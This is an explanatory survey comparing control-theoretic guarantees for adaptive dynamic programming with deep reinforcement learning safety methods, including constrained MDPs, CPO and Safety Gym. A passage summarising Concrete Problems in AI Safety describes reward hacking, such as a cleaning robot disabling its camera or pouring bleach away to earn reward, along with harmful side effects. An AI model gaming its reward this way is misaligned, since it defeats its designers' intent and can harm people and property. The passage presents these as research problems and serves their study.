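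Researchers also disagree about what ADP stands for. Werbos, operations researchers and Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida read it as *approximate* dynamic programming, while others say *adaptive*. *Temporal-Differential Learning in Continuous Environments* (Bian and Jiang, 2020) uses "adaptive (or approximate)". Wallace and Si use ADP and reinforcement learning as synonyms.

Much of the work on stability is in continuous time, because most machines obey differential equations. Continuous time also has a practical advantage, according to Tao Bian and Zhong-Ping Jiang, because a learner that uses short time steps has a discount factor close to 1 at each step, which slows convergence, and one that uses long steps updates too rarely. Draguna Vrabie and Frank Lewis published integral reinforcement learning in 2009, and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Lewis published an online actor-critic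 in 2010. Yu Jiang and Zhong-Ping Jiang followed with robust ADP in 2014, and Bian and Zhong-Ping Jiang published a value-iteration method in 2022. The first three methods build on an algorithm from the 1960s.

### Kleinman's algorithm

*Policy iteration* alternates between computing the cost-to-go of the current controller and building a new controller that would be optimal if that cost-to-go applied from the next moment on. In 1968 David Kleinman proved that this works for the linear-quadratic regulator in continuous time.

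Take the one-variable plant from the adaptive control example with a = 1,

dx/dt = x + u,

and let cost accumulate at the rate x² + u². Under u = −kx the state changes at the rate (1 − k)x, so it dies away if k is above 1. The cost-to-go then has the form px², and it must fall exactly as fast as cost accumulates:

2p(1 − k)x² = −(1 + k²)x², so p = (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)).

The improved controller applies the u that minimises x² + u² + 2px(x + u), the present cost rate plus the rate of change of px². This gives u = −px, so p is also the next gain.

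| Step | Gain, starting from 3 | Gain, starting from 0.5 | Gain, starting from 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 101.0 |
| 2 | 2.4167 | −0.5694 | 51.0 |
| 3 | 2.4142 | −0.4219 | 26.0 |
| Limit | 2.4142 | −0.4142 | 2.4142 |

Three steps take the gain from 3 to the optimum, 1 + √2, accurate to four decimal places. Kleinman's theorem covers any number of state variables. If the first controller stabilises the plant, every later one does too, the cost never rises from one controller to the next, and the sequence converges to the optimum. Each step requires solving only a linear equation, whereas the Riccati equation is quadratic.

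A gain of 0.5 does not stabilise the plant. The state grows and the true cost is infinite, but the formula is valid only if the state dies away, so it gives an impossible cost of −1.25. Continuing the method despite this failure leads to 1 − √2, the other root of the Riccati equation, under which x grows faster than with no control. Bradtke found the same problem in Q-learning.

A gain of 1.01 barely stabilises the plant. The theorem still holds, but the first update raises the gain to 101. With the unmodelled delay of a tenth of a second from the earlier example, the loop is unstable for gains above about 15, so this update would destabilise a real plant.

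For nonlinear plants, the optimal cost-to-go satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a differential equation that rarely has a closed-form solution. Policy iteration replaces it with a series of linear equations. If the dynamics are *affine in the input*, meaning that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the improved action is given by a formula, so the controller doesn't have to search for it. With a single action, a cost rate Q(x) + Ru² and a current cost-to-go V, that action is −g(x)V′(x)/(2R). Wallace and Si restate the guarantee for this case that if the first controller stabilises the plant on some region of states, so does every later one, and the region of attraction never shrinks.

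### Measuring the cost instead of calculating it

Integral reinforcement learning replaces part of the model with measurements. Over any interval, the cost-to-go at the start equals the cost paid during the interval plus the cost-to-go at the end. Suppose the gain is 3 and the state starts at 1. After half a second the sensors show a state of 0.368, and the cost has added up to 2.162. Therefore

p = 2.162 + p × 0.368², which gives p = 2.5,

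as before. This calculation never used the plant's behaviour without control. The designer still has to know g, the way the action enters, because the improvement step uses it. For larger plants, the designer writes the cost-to-go as a weighted sum of *basis functions* such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Each interval supplies one equation, and least squares finds the weights.

Sensors take discrete samples, so the integral has to be approximated with a numerical rule. Cao and Pan (2024), in *Impact of Computation in Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Control*, found that the choice of rule can change control performance significantly. For the trapezoidal rule, which joins the samples with straight lines, they proved a local convergence rate that improves with the square of the number of samples. In the example, sampling every tenth of a second gives p = 2.533. Sampling twice as often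 gives p = 2.508, which cuts the error to a quarter.

A good controller also makes its own data less informative. After three seconds in the example, x has fallen to 0.0025, so a sensor error of 0.001, harmless at the start, is now 40 per cent of the true value. The original method does not let the designer probe the plant, because its equation holds only while the plant runs under the controller whose cost is being measured. Robust ADP adds a term for the difference between the action applied and the action that controller would have taken. The designer can then probe the plant and reuse the same batch of data in every iteration.

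### An actor and a critic that learn together

Policy iteration finishes evaluating a controller before changing it. Vamvoudakis and Lewis let both processes run continuously on the operating plant, with an actor and a critic like those that deep reinforcement learning also uses. In the example, let the critic's estimate be cx² and the actor's action −wx. If the estimate were right for this actor, the cost rate and the rate of change of cx² would add up to zero. The remainder is the *Bellman error*,

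δ = [1 + w² + 2c(1 − w)]x².

The critic adjusts c by gradient descent on δ², and the actor moves w towards c.

The plant is already running while w is still wrong, so the designer needs a proof that covers the learning period. Makumi, Sweatland and colleagues, in *Guaranteed and Safe Learning Methods*, give one for a later design of this type. Reduced to one critic weight and one actor weight, their Lyapunov function is

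V*(x) + (critic error)²/(2Γ) + (actor error)²/2,

where V* is the optimal cost-to-go and Γ sets the critic's learning speed. This is the adaptive control proof with V* in place of x²/2. Nobody knows V*, but like the ideal gain k* it appears only in the proof. In the example, V* falls at the rate (6.83 + 4.83e)x², where e is the actor's error, w − 2.414. If e is below −1.41, the gain is too low to stabilise the plant and V* rises. The weight errors must then shrink fast enough for the total to fall anyway.

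They shrink only if the data stay informative. Since δ is proportional to x², the critic stops learning as x approaches zero, even if c is still wrong. The proofs therefore require persistent excitation, which designers try to provide by adding a probing signal to the action. But probing keeps pushing the state away from its target, and a finite set of basis functions rarely fits V* exactly. Both effects add positive constants to the bound on the Lyapunov function's rate of change, as the disturbance did in the proof for leakage.

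The usual conclusion is therefore *uniform ultimate boundedness*, meaning that the state and the weight errors enter some neighbourhood of their targets within a finite time and stay there. This does not guarantee that the state reaches zero or that the controller becomes optimal.

A designer can reduce the probing needed by evaluating the Bellman error at states the plant isn't visiting. With the plant's equations, the designer can calculate δ at x = 1 while the real plant sits at zero. Makumi and colleagues train a deep network online to supply the missing equations, and their rule adapts all its layers, which proofs in adaptive control seldom allow. In a simulation, the root-mean-square state was 66 per cent smaller than with a network whose inner layers followed no such rule. However, the deep network's own learning still requires persistent excitation.

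### What each method assumes

The four continuous-time methods differ in how much of the model they need and in what they prove.

| Method | Model required | Data required | Proved for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral reinforcement learning | How the action enters | New data for each controller, no probing | Every controller stabilises it |
| Online actor-critic | All of it | Persistent excitation | State and weight errors are ultimately bounded |
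| Robust ADP | None | One batch with enough excitation | Every controller stabilises it |
| Value iteration | None | One batch with enough excitation | The state ends up in a small region around the target |

All four methods assume dynamics affine in the input, and the first three need a stabilising controller to start. Value iteration, which updates the cost-to-go without first evaluating a controller, does not need a stabilising one in theory. But the state has to stay within a fixed region while the designer collects data, and Bian and Jiang suggested restarting the plant whenever the state leaves that region. Wallace and Si object that a plant in operation can't be restarted, so a designer will probably need a stabilising controller for value iteration too.

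The guarantees apply on a *compact set*, a closed and bounded region of states. The learned cost-to-go can be made as close to the optimum on this set as the designer wants by using "sufficiently many" basis functions, but the theorems do not specify how many. For nonlinear plants, there is also no known systematic way to choose a probing signal that provides persistent excitation, or to check that a signal does.

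Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif (2019), in *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints*, call stability under approximation a "notoriously hard problem". They start from a Lyapunov function that the designer already has and allow the actor only those actions that make it fall fast enough, whatever the critic has learned. The state then converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size the designer sets. Learning can lower the control cost, but the stability comes from the designer's Lyapunov function.

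### Tests on small problems

Wallace and Si ran all four methods on problems far smaller than a typical application. Their first three tests used a plant with two state variables, taken from Vrabie and Lewis (2009), whose optimal cost-to-go has an exact formula, ½x₁² + x₂² + x₂⁴. They tried 80 starting states and recorded the *condition number* of the equations for the weights, which measures roughly how much relative errors in the data can grow in the solution. At a condition number of 10⁵, an error of one part in a million can grow to 10 per cent. The actor-critic uses gradient descent and solves no such equations.

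| Test | Basis functions for the cost-to-go | Integral RL | Robust ADP | Value iteration (worse of two matrices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3 in the exact formula | about 10⁵ | about 10 | about 10⁶ |
| 2 | The same 3 and x₁x₂ | 5.6 × 10⁵ | about 20 | 6.9 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 7, without x₂⁴ | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 155 | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| 4, pole on a cart | 10 | about 10⁶ | above 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10¹³ |

With exactly the right basis functions and moderate probing, all four methods found the optimal weights, apart from a few outliers. The third test is more realistic, because a designer rarely knows the formula in advance. An ordinary regression showed that the seven functions could fit the true cost-to-go quite accurately. Yet the weights in integral reinforcement learning drifted and then diverged, while the weights in robust ADP settled on values that depended on the starting state. In the run that Wallace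 and Si plotted, neither method's learned cost-to-go was even positive everywhere away from the target. Value iteration diverged, and the actor-critic lost control of the plant within about half a minute.

So the methods failed even though the basis functions were good enough. According to the theorems, adding functions eventually brings the answer as close to the optimum as required. In practice, each added function worsens the conditioning, and the numerical computation failed long before there were enough functions for the theorems' guarantee to apply. The actor-critic failed because probing with an amplitude above about 3.5 eventually destabilised the plant, while weaker probing produced too little information to learn from.

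The fourth test was to balance a pole on a cart. Wallace and Si calculated a starting controller from the linear-quadratic regulator, and it already kept the pole up. None of the four methods improved on it. Integral reinforcement learning could no longer balance the pole after two updates, and robust ADP never produced a stabilising controller. The actor-critic's weights hardly changed, and value iteration's weights diverged.

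Some of these tests were harsher than the original ones. Vrabie and Lewis had kept their data informative by collecting it from several runs with random starting states. Wallace and Si ruled this out because it can't be done on an operating plant. They also could not get the published learning rule for the actor to work, so they used a modified rule from its authors' code. The stability proof does not cover the modified rule. These choices do not explain the results of the other two methods, though. Robust ADP, for example, could not learn to balance a pole from data gathered while another controller was balancing it.

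The criticism came from inside the field, as Si had published on learning control since 2001. Song, Wu and colleagues featured the review in *CIS Publication Spotlight*, a column of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society.

### The hypersonic vehicle

Wallace and Si trace part of the trouble to a conflict between learning and control. A probing signal added to the action is a disturbance, and a good controller suppresses disturbances. In the one-variable plant, a constant signal d moves the state to d/(k − 1), which is half of d at a gain of 3 but about a hundredth of d at a gain of 100. If the engineer instead has the controller track a reference r, with u = −k(x − r), the state settles at kr/(k − 1). That is 1.5r at a gain of 3 and 1.01r at a gain of 100, so raising the gain no longer suppresses the excitation.

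*Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wallace and Si, 2023) tests this on a simulated hypersonic vehicle flying at Mach 15. The vehicle is unstable, and it loses lift at first when the elevator pitches it up. The vehicle's controller weakened probing signals in the flight-path angle by a factor of about 20 even at the most favourable frequency. Wallace and Si changed integral reinforcement learning in three steps, and the worst condition number fell at each step.

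| Version | Worst condition number |
|---|---|
| Original method | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| With probing and reuse of data | 7.5 × 10⁶ |
| With reference commands as well | 8.8 × 10⁵ |
| With separate learning for airspeed and flight-path angle | 123 and 4,810 |

The figure for the original method is partly hypothetical. The method's first update made the vehicle unstable, so Wallace and Si could get a figure only by keeping the starting controller throughout.

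The new method provably produces the same sequence of controllers as Kleinman's algorithm, so his guarantees apply to it too. But it learns only the linear gains that are optimal for the vehicle's equations near one flight condition, which is a narrower goal than the optimal nonlinear controller that the four earlier methods aim for. It also needs a stabilising initial controller and a partial model.

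When the model was exact, there was almost nothing to learn, since the starting gain on airspeed was 4.3570 and the optimal gain was 4.3577. That run shows only that learning no longer breaks down. In a more informative run, the wings produced 25 per cent less lift than the model predicted. The starting controller overshot a commanded change in flight-path angle by 12.4 per cent and took 16.8 seconds to settle. The learned controller overshot by 8.0 per cent and settled in 10.3 seconds, close to the true optimum of 7.6 per cent and 10.0 seconds.

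Others had also used linear models. Jiang, Bian and Gao describe applications to human movement and connected vehicles in *Learning-Based Control*, but when Wallace and Si looked at attempts to apply the four methods to real systems, they generally found simplified plants. One group reduced a wheel-legged robot to a linear pendulum model, then used value iteration to balance it. Jiang and Jiang's work on power systems assumed partly linear dynamics, which turns the nonlinear algorithm into a series of linear equations.

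Even a well-excited plant can give poorly conditioned equations if its variables differ greatly in size. In Wallace and Si's *Modulation-Enhanced Excitation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Symmetric Kronecker Products* (2023), the equations for a plant with one fast and one slow variable have a condition number of 138, because limits on the action keep the slow variable's swings about ten times smaller. They rescale the variables before solving, much like a change of units, and prove that the guarantees still hold.

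### Discrete time, and work since 2024

Wallace and Si contrast this record with that of discrete-time methods. The successes they list include controlling an Apache helicopter, damping oscillations in power grids, treating waste water, tuning robotic knee prostheses, and playing Atari games and Go with deep reinforcement learning. Si co-authored the papers they cite for the first four.

Discrete time may not explain the difference. The deep learning systems on the list used many-layered networks, while the continuous-time methods used fixed basis functions, and a program that plays Go can lose millions of games without causing damage. Wallace and Si call for a systematic comparison to find the cause. Wallace's dissertation, *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2024), divides the continuous-time methods into two schools. He writes that ADP has "elegant theoretical results" but has not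 been shown to produce meaningful controllers, while deep reinforcement learning has produced impressive solutions but still lacks guarantees.

Some of the newer work has appeared in machine-learning venues. Wallace and Si developed the use of reference commands in *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2024). Their *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) combines a partial model with measured data and again relies on Kleinman's algorithm for convergence and stability.

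Lee, an ADP researcher, and Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had already crossed this boundary in *Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space* (2017), which develops integral policy iteration for a general class of problems. Wallace and Si consider its assumptions quite stringent. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025) offers a model-free method for a practical problem that the older theory mostly left aside. The system evolves continuously, but data are available only at discrete times, which may be irregular, far apart and outside the designer's control.

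## Deep RL safety: learn from reward, limit expected harm

Most of the proofs described so far would not help someone who wants a robot to clean an office. Nobody can write equations of motion for an office, and the task has no equilibrium because people keep making new messes. The robot also observes its surroundings through a camera, and even a small grey image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers. Approximating the cost-to-go with every product of two of them would take almost 25 million basis functions, whereas ADP methods failed with only seven in Wallace and Si's tests.

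Even if engineers overcame all this and proved the robot stable, its objective could still lead it to do harm, because a stability proof takes the objective as given. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If knocking the vase over is quicker, the robot will probably do so. Its controller can be stable, in that the box's distance from its target shrinks to zero, even though the robot breaks the vase on the way. A barrier function could protect the vase, but only if the designer had thought of the vase, and an office contains too many such things to list.

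This is the best argument for machine-learning researchers' approach. They let an agent learn from reward and raw observations in tasks nobody can model, then ask how to keep it from doing harm.

### Training an agent in simulation

The standard method is the actor-critic scheme that ADP also uses, with large neural networks as both actor and critic. Vernade and colleagues work through an example with Half-Cheetah, a simulated six-jointed robot rewarded for running forward. The training program repeats four steps.

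1. The actor network reads the state and outputs an average torque and a spread for each joint. The program draws the actual torques at random from these ranges, so the robot keeps trying variations on its current behaviour.
2. The simulator computes the next state and the reward. The program stores both, with the old state and the action, in a *replay buffer* that holds the latest 100,000 steps.
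3. The program draws 256 stored steps at random and uses them to bring the critic closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.
4. It adjusts the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic.

The robot learned to run after about 200,000 steps and improved little over the rest of the million-step run. Its mistakes wasted only computing time, because a simulated robot doesn't break and the program can restart it at any time. The same is true of video games, where, as Amodei and colleagues note, the worst outcome of a reckless experiment is a lower score.

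The method has few guarantees. Vernade and colleagues point out that the critic's updates can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that the algorithm searches for the best final policy without regard to performance during learning. In *Reinforcement learning for control*, Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) warn control engineers that AI researchers often use "stability" to mean that the learning algorithm converges, not that the plant's state stays bounded.

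Failures matter once the policy is used outside the simulator. When Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in the trained robot's joints, a change that lubrication might cause, its performance dropped drastically.

### Wrong objectives and unsafe exploration

Researchers studied safe reinforcement learning before they applied deep learning to it. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning to maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter, during learning or afterwards. They sorted its methods into two families. The first changes what the agent maximises, for instance by using the worst-case return, penalising variance or adding an explicit constraint. The second changes how the agent explores, by giving it outside knowledge or a measure of risk to guide it.

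*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* broadened the subject a year later. It defined an accident as a case in which a designer had one task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where the design went wrong.

| Problem | What went wrong | Example with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective is wrong | It knocks over a vase to clean faster |
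| Reward hacking | The objective is wrong | It disables its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too costly to check often | It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | The objective is right, but learning does damage | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The objective is right, but conditions have changed | It uses factory cleaning methods in an office |

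Wrong objectives are hard to repair. Penalising every change to the room would stop the robot from breaking the vase, but it would also make the robot resist changes that people make. A designer could instead penalise only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Reward hacking is also hard to prevent. If the robot's reward is proportional to the bleach it uses, because bleach use normally tracks how much it cleans, it can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

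Safe exploration is much closer to what control engineers study. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over near the ground. They accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and designers know them all in advance, but doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid. They also suggest letting a quadcopter explore freely as long as it is high enough for a trusted controller to rescue it, which amounts to exploring inside a region of attraction.

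Deep reinforcement learning had no better solution to wrong objectives than control theory did. *Concrete Problems* mostly offered preliminary ideas, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small puzzles on a grid. Two standard deep learning agents learned to maximise the reward they observed, and failed the puzzles in which that reward left out part of what the designer wanted. This was expected, because neither algorithm had a way to detect the omission. The technical work described below mostly addressed safe exploration, in which the designer can already specify what counts as harm.

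### Reward with a limit on cost

The usual way to say it is a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent receives a reward r and, separately, a cost c, such as 1 for each step in a forbidden area. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = expected sum of γᵗr

while keeping

J_C(π) = expected sum of γᵗc ≤ d,

where t counts the steps and d is a limit that the designer chooses. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The mathematician Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999. If the problem is finite and the model known, linear programming solves it exactly.

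For larger problems most researchers use the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a price. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it in terms that come down to this loop:

1. Choose a price λ ≥ 0 and replace the reward with r − λc.
2. Improve the policy for this new reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Measure the policy's expected cost J_C.
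4. Change λ to λ + α(J_C − d), or to zero if that is negative, and return to step 2. Here α sets how fast the price moves.

A delivery robot can take two routes. The fast route earns 10 but ends in a crash 5 per cent of the time, while the slow route earns 6 and never ends in a crash. A crash counts as 1 unit of harm, and the limit on expected harm is 0.01. The routes are equally good when 10 − 0.05λ = 6, so the fast route is better when λ is below 80 and the slow route is better when λ is above 80. If α = 600 and the robot finds the better route every time, the run goes as follows.

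| Update | Price λ | Route | Crash risk | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 24, 48, 72 | Fast | 5% | +24 each time |
| 5 to 7 | 96, 90, 84 | Slow | 0 | −6 each time |
| 8 | 78 | Fast | 5% | +24 |
| 9 to 12 | 102, 96, 90, 84 | Slow | 0 | −6 each time |
| 13 | 78 | Fast | 5% | +24 |

From then on the robot takes the fast route once in every five updates. Its average crash risk is exactly 1 per cent and its average reward is 6.8, the most that the limit allows. No single policy in the table achieves these averages. A single policy would have to pick the fast route at random one time in five, and Altman's theory allows for optimal policies that have to randomise. The robot also spent its first four updates at five times the permitted risk.

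### Constrained policy optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every policy during training within the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, CPO, solves a new problem at each update instead of gradually adjusting a penalty on cost: find the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit and which stays close to the current policy. It must stay close because all the data come from the current policy, so the estimates are reliable only for policies that behave similarly. If a bad step takes the policy over the limit and no nearby policy is within it, the next update ignores reward and only lowers the cost.

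They proved a bound on how far one such update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the permitted distance between the two policies, and ε is the most that a single action chosen by the new policy can change the expected future cost at any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The theorem explains why small steps are sensible, but it doesn't give engineers a number they can rely on.

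The experiments were more encouraging, as CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. The agents ranged from a point with nine state variables to a humanoid with 102. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty weight on the cost during training, usually ended near the limit but strayed from it along the way. For example, a four-legged "ant" roughly obeyed the limit for about 350 updates, then learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting the point agent with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept it within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

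Achiam and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative, a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1, the ant ignored the zone and committed a huge number of safety violations. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A designer who has to guess the penalty may therefore miss the useful range, which is a good practical reason to set a limit instead.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, published on 21 November 2019, gave the field a common test. Simulated robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. According to Packt Hub, it had 18 tasks for safe exploration and nine more for checking performance without the safety requirements.

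In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They conceded that researchers trained agents mostly in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal". They expected this to change because some things, such as how people interact with an AI system, are too hard to simulate. The simulated crashes in Safety Gym were therefore meant as preparation for training in the real world.

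Many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Achiam and Amodei with proposing another measure, the average cost over all of training. The two measures can differ widely. The delivery robot ended up at its limit on average, but it took the fast route in six of the first 13 updates, so its crash risk over that period was 2.3 per cent.

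Lagrangian methods also did better than CPO on the new tasks, which reversed the result of the 2017 comparison, and Achiam's own work went in a different direction. Later work, such as *GUARD* (2023), extended Safety Gym. The literature grew quickly. For *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) searched for papers on safe or risk-aware reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022 and found 418. They started in 2017 partly because fewer earlier papers had practical applications. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still described the study of these algorithms as in its early stages, and contrasted it with the long history of safe control.

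### What an expected limit permits

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes satisfies the constraint. Over a million episodes, that policy crashes about 10,000 times, and the constraint doesn't require the algorithm to prevent any of those crashes.

The average also runs over starting states. A robot that crashes every time it starts beside a certain door, and only then, meets the limit if it starts there in one episode out of a hundred. A control engineer would say that this state lies outside the safe set and would want to know where the set ends, which can't be determined from the expected cost.

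Discounting loosens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at step 500 in every episode would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by not discounting crashes, but the other two problems remain.

An average is the right measure for some purposes. A limit on fuel use, wear or minor faults is naturally a limit on a total, and in a random world there may be no policy that rules out every failure. But an average poorly describes what most people mean when they say that a robot must not hit anyone. Someone also has to write the cost function, and a designer who never thought of the vase will leave it out of the cost as easily as out of the reward.

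### When the optimal policy is unstable

Discounting the reward causes a separate problem. In the broom example, the optimal controller became unstable only when γ fell below about 0.16, a value that nobody would choose. Other plants are less forgiving. Take

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + u(k), with cost 0.001x² + u² at each step.

The state grows by 5 per cent a step if left alone, and the cost function treats deviations as cheap and effort as expensive. The Bellman equation for J(x) = px² gives u = −1.05γpx/(1 + γp) and

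γp² + (1 − 0.001γ − 1.1025γ)p − 0.001 = 0.

For γ = 0.9, the positive root is p = 0.0297, and the next state is 1.05x/(1 + 0.9p) = 1.023x. The optimal controller only slows the growth, so the state keeps doubling about every 31 steps.

As with the broom, this growth is optimal because later costs count for less. Their weight falls by 10 per cent a step, while the square of the state grows by only 4.6 per cent. An agent that learned the optimal policy would slowly lose control of the plant. The cost-to-go 0.0297x² rises as the state grows, so it isn't a Lyapunov function.

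| Discount factor γ | Optimal action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.027x | 1.023x |
| 0.935 | −0.050x | 1.000x |
| 0.99 | −0.097x | 0.953x |
| 1 (no discount) | −0.106x | 0.944x |

The obvious solution, which Buşoniu and colleagues also suggest, is to discount less. Here any γ above about 0.935 gives a stable controller, but the threshold depends on the plant. If the state grows by only 0.5% per step and its cost is 0.00001x², the optimal controller is still unstable at γ = 0.99, a common choice in deep reinforcement learning. An engineer can calculate the threshold from the plant's equations, which a model-free agent doesn't have.

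Less discounting also makes learning harder. In a finite problem, each round of Bellman updates shrinks the worst error by a factor of γ, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about ten times as many rounds. The same change makes the bound for CPO 110 times looser at the same ε. Without discounting, the total cost can be infinite for every policy that fails to stabilise the plant, so control engineers who set γ to 1 have to deal with stability first.

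Another reply is that stability is not the goal of most tasks. A game of Go has no equilibrium to return to, and Half-Cheetah's position is supposed to grow without limit. Buşoniu and colleagues describe a philosophical difference between AI researchers, who take the reward as given and ask how much of it an agent can collect, and control researchers, who often use the cost mainly to express a requirement for stability. The reply is convincing for games but weaker for a legged robot, which may not need a limit on its speed but has to keep its lean and joint angles bounded to continue running.

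### Limits at every step

Researchers can also replace the average with a requirement at each step, c(x, u) ≤ d, which is close to what control engineers mean by safety. In the last example, a wall at x = 10 would force the agent to act before the state reached it. The agent could still let x drift close to the wall and hold it there with u = −0.05x, which would be safe but not stable.

Kushwaha and colleagues say that such hard constraints are difficult to learn, and that designers often enforce them with external safety filters that correct the agent's actions. They give torque limits as an example, since exceeding one even once can ruin a motor. They still call constrained Markov decision processes the prevalent formalism in 2026, so constraints that apply at every step have so far supplemented limits on expected cost rather than replaced them. The algorithms have changed more than the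 formalism. Successors to CPO refine its steps, and other methods add variables to the state or learn from recorded data.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) builds the stricter requirement into the value function. Each state has a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative where the agent must not be. The safety value of an action is roughly the smallest margin the agent will have afterwards under worst-case disturbances. The algorithm learns this value and uses it to cap the future reward credited to the action, so a large reward cannot make up for a route that hits a wall.

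For finite problems, the policy provably keeps the agent safe at all times once learning has converged. With neural networks, violations after training were close to zero on simulated tasks, including some from a successor to Safety Gym. But the guarantee doesn't cover the training period, when exploration causes harm. The safety value also contains a discount factor, and it identifies the safe states exactly only as that factor approaches 1.

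The tests were again in simulation, seven years after Ray and colleagues had predicted a shift to the real world. Language models reached the public first. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Safety Gym, reproduced by Packt Hub, had given two examples of safety requirements, "not driving off a cliff, not writing abusive content". Several people behind this work, among the best-known researchers in the field, then turned to language models. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped to create ChatGPT. Their careers don't show how much of the field followed them, and the surveys and algorithms of 2026 show that work on constrained reinforcement learning continued without them.

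## One learning problem analysed by both sides

Suppose a program predicts a building's electricity use every hour from a list of measurements, or *features*, such as the temperature and the time of day. After each prediction it receives the actual figure and adjusts its parameters. This problem is studied in both adaptive control and online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving in a stream. Both fields use gradient descent, so Gibson and Acharya could compare the two fields' proofs directly.

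Write x(t) for the features at step t, and suppose the true answer is θ*·x(t), a weighted sum with fixed but unknown weights θ*. If θ(t) is the current estimate of the weights, the prediction error is e(t) = θ(t)·x(t) − θ*·x(t) and the loss is e²/2. The update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) e(t) x(t),

where η(t) is the step size. The two fields choose η(t) differently because they want to prove different things.

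### Regret and the shrinking step

Online learning researchers measure a learner by its *regret*, which is its total loss over T steps minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of parameters in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero. The idea comes from work on repeated games in the 1950s. An opponent who picks the loss at every step can make any player lose heavily, so comparing the player with the best fixed strategy is a fairer measure of skill than total loss.

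The standard theorem assumes that the loss is convex, that its gradient is never larger than some number G, and that the parameters lie in a known set of diameter D. If an update takes the estimate outside the set, the program moves it back to the nearest point inside. The step size shrinks over time as η(t) = D/(G√t).

The proof follows the squared distance between the estimate and the best fixed parameters. Convexity means that a step with a large excess loss also has a gradient that pulls the estimate towards the best parameters. Adding up all the steps cancels most of the distance terms and leaves

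regret ≤ D²/(2η(T)) + (G²/2)(η(1) + … + η(T)) ≤ 1.5GD√T.

Small steps make the first term large and large steps make the second term large. Shrinking them as 1/√t balances the two.

This theorem covers any convex loss, even one that an adversary changes at every step, and Gibson and Acharya concede that the control proof is much less general. But a bound of √T allows mistakes to go on forever, which may be acceptable in predicting electricity use but not in an autopilot. For example, a learner that loses 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in between, has a regret of about √T, yet its error never settles at zero.

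### The step scaled by the features

The control proof uses the step size

η(t) = α/(m + |x(t)|²), with α between 0 and 2 and m > 0.

It does not shrink with time, but it is small whenever the features are large. The Lyapunov function is the squared parameter error, V = |θ(t) − θ*|². Substituting the update gives

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ −α(2 − α) e(t)²/(m + |x(t)|²).

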